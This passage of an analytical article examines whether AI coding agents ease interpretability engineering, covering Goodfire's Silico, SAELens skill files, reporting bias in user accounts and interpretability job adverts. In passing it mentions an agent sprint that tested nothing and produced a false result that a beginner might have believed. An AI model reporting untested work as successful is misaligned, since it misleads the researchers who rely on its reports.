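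According to the show notes, a subscription covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 per experiment. The price includes credits users can exchange for GPU time, but a month's fee would pay for only about one of the comparisons on real language models that Chanin describes. Most of the experiments must therefore be smaller, or run on the customer's own machines.

The first reason Balsam gave for choosing Silico over a general coding agent was infrastructure. He said interpretability on trillion-parameter models was very hard to set up and that Goodfire had solved the problem. He also credited the company's researchers, who wrote the agent's skills, prompts and tools by hand. *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire's product page, similarly presents an agent that plans and runs experiments, alongside a workspace built on Goodfire's own infrastructure.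 A customer's agent can use that infrastructure without building it. Balsam has a commercial interest in calling the problem hard, but customers would have less reason to pay for this part of Silico if Claude Code could set up the infrastructure reliably.

It isn't clear how much agents helped Goodfire build the infrastructure. The February 2026 post about collecting activations from Kimi K2 doesn't mention them. But Goodfire had written months earlier that all its researchers and engineers used AI tools every day, so they probably used some for this work. The three engineers describe the main design decisions as their own, but an agent may have written much of the code that implemented them.

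None of these users describes an agent building a distributed shuffle or repairing a dictionary split across many machines. The nearest examples are smaller, such as the adapters that Claude drafts for TransformerLens and the hooks that agents added to *vLLM-Lens*. Laboratories may use agents for larger jobs without reporting it, since they rarely write about storage systems that work.

### Instruction files for SAELens

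Some developers try to give a general agent specialist knowledge through "skills", which are written instructions, often with example code, that the agent reads when a task calls for them. Claude Code Plugin Marketplace's *Sparse Autoencoder Training* lists one for SAELens from Orchestra Research's repository `ai-research-skills`. AIMCP's *sparse-autoencoder-training* lists a skill of the same name from another repository, `claude-code-templates`. According to its description, that skill covers training and analysing SAEs and looking for interpretable concepts.

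A good file could prevent some silent mistakes with short rules, such as one to check that the dataset's tokens match the model, if someone has thought to include them.

Such files also go out of date, as happened to the guide that Nous Research hosts. An outdated setting usually causes an error, which an agent can fix. Outdated advice is more dangerous when the code still runs, for example if a file recommends fewer active latents than later research supports. When several repositories have their own versions, a correction in one doesn't automatically reach the others.

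AIMCP's description of its skill doesn't cite any test of whether the skill helps. Researchers could test this by comparing how many silent faults the same agent catches with and without the skill file. They would also need to test the agent with only SAELens' own documentation, because the file may add little to it.

### Who writes these reports

People are more likely to write about an agent that worked than about one that failed. Two users reported high scores on SynthSAEBench, but nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. The second user had relied on a set of research agents built by Clément Dumas, the developer of nnterp. In what appears to be his reply under Chanin's post, Dumas was glad that the agents did well on a clearly defined task, but wrote that he had struggled to get good enough results on more open-ended ones.

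The users are also unusually skilled. Chanin helped design the benchmark and knows SAE code well enough to suspect that a sprint had tested nothing. His experience shows what an agent can do for an expert who reads its reports. A beginner could have started the loop with the same short prompt, but might have believed the false result.

Neither Chanin nor Goodfire compares the agents' work with an alternative. Chanin could have run an ordinary automated search over the settings already in his code, using the same GPU for the same number of hours. Two of the agent's five improvements came from those settings. The difference between the search's result and the agent's would show how much the agent's reading and programming added. For Goodfire, a useful comparison would be the time similar projects took with and without Scribe, including the hours people spent checking its results.

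### What laboratories advertise for

Companies with the best agents still hire people for this engineering, which suggests that agents have not taken it over. In a January 2026 copy of its posting for *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic asks for 5 to 10 or more years of experience building software and offers $315,000 to $560,000 a year. The sample projects include a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations, and training across many GPUs. A job board still listed the role on 21 July 2026.

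The advert's list of projects is weak evidence of what the team needs now. It includes building Garçon, which Anthropic already had by 2024, and shuffling, which the company said that year it no longer had to think about. The advert also lists work on Claude 3.5 Haiku as the team's most recent. Much of the text probably comes from earlier versions.

The change in the experience requirement may be more informative. The April 2024 version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* listed "significant software engineering experience" without a number of years. A company whose agents handle routine programming might well prefer senior engineers, who can judge the results. But a recruiter could also have changed the wording to reduce the number of applications.

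Anthropic's August 2026 job posting, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, is for one of the first members of a new infrastructure effort. The work includes managing petabytes of research data, scheduling large groups of accelerators, and building secure environments where researchers can experiment directly on the weights of frontier models. The engineer would also work on "agentic engineering" to keep researchers moving fast, so Anthropic expects people in this role to use or support agents. The role requires no research experience and pays $320,000 to $485,000.

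The sample projects in the August advert concern storage costs, fair access to machines, monitoring and security, and none involves training a dictionary. This might mean that Anthropic now has fewer problems with training, or that its research engineers handle those problems while the new team handles the supporting infrastructure.

Other employers combine the two kinds of work. In a June 2026 copy of its *Researcher, Interpretability* listing, OpenAI asks for someone with at least two years of research engineering who will publish research and also "engineer infrastructure for studying model internals at scale". Goodfire, which sells an agent for this field, was also recruiting engineers. Its *Machine Learning Engineer* listing, with a salary of $200,000 to $400,000, was still on an investor's job board in April 2026, more than six months after it first appeared. Anthropic's *Software Engineer,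 Research Infrastructure* (2026), published on 10 September, describes a general team facing rapidly growing demand, so the team's needs may have little to do with interpretability.

A job advert shows that a company is willing to pay for certain skills, but not how many people it hired, how long the position stayed empty, or how much of the new hires' code agents will write. Hiring can even increase because agents work well. If each researcher can run ten times as many experiments, the team needs engineers to add storage, expand scheduling and improve security.

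Measuring whether agents reduce the burden would require comparing the engineer-hours spent on similar projects before and after a team adopted agents. Job adverts don't give these figures, and most come from companies that manage petabytes of data and offer salaries of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A university group with the same storage problem is more likely to choose a smaller model than to advertise for an engineer.
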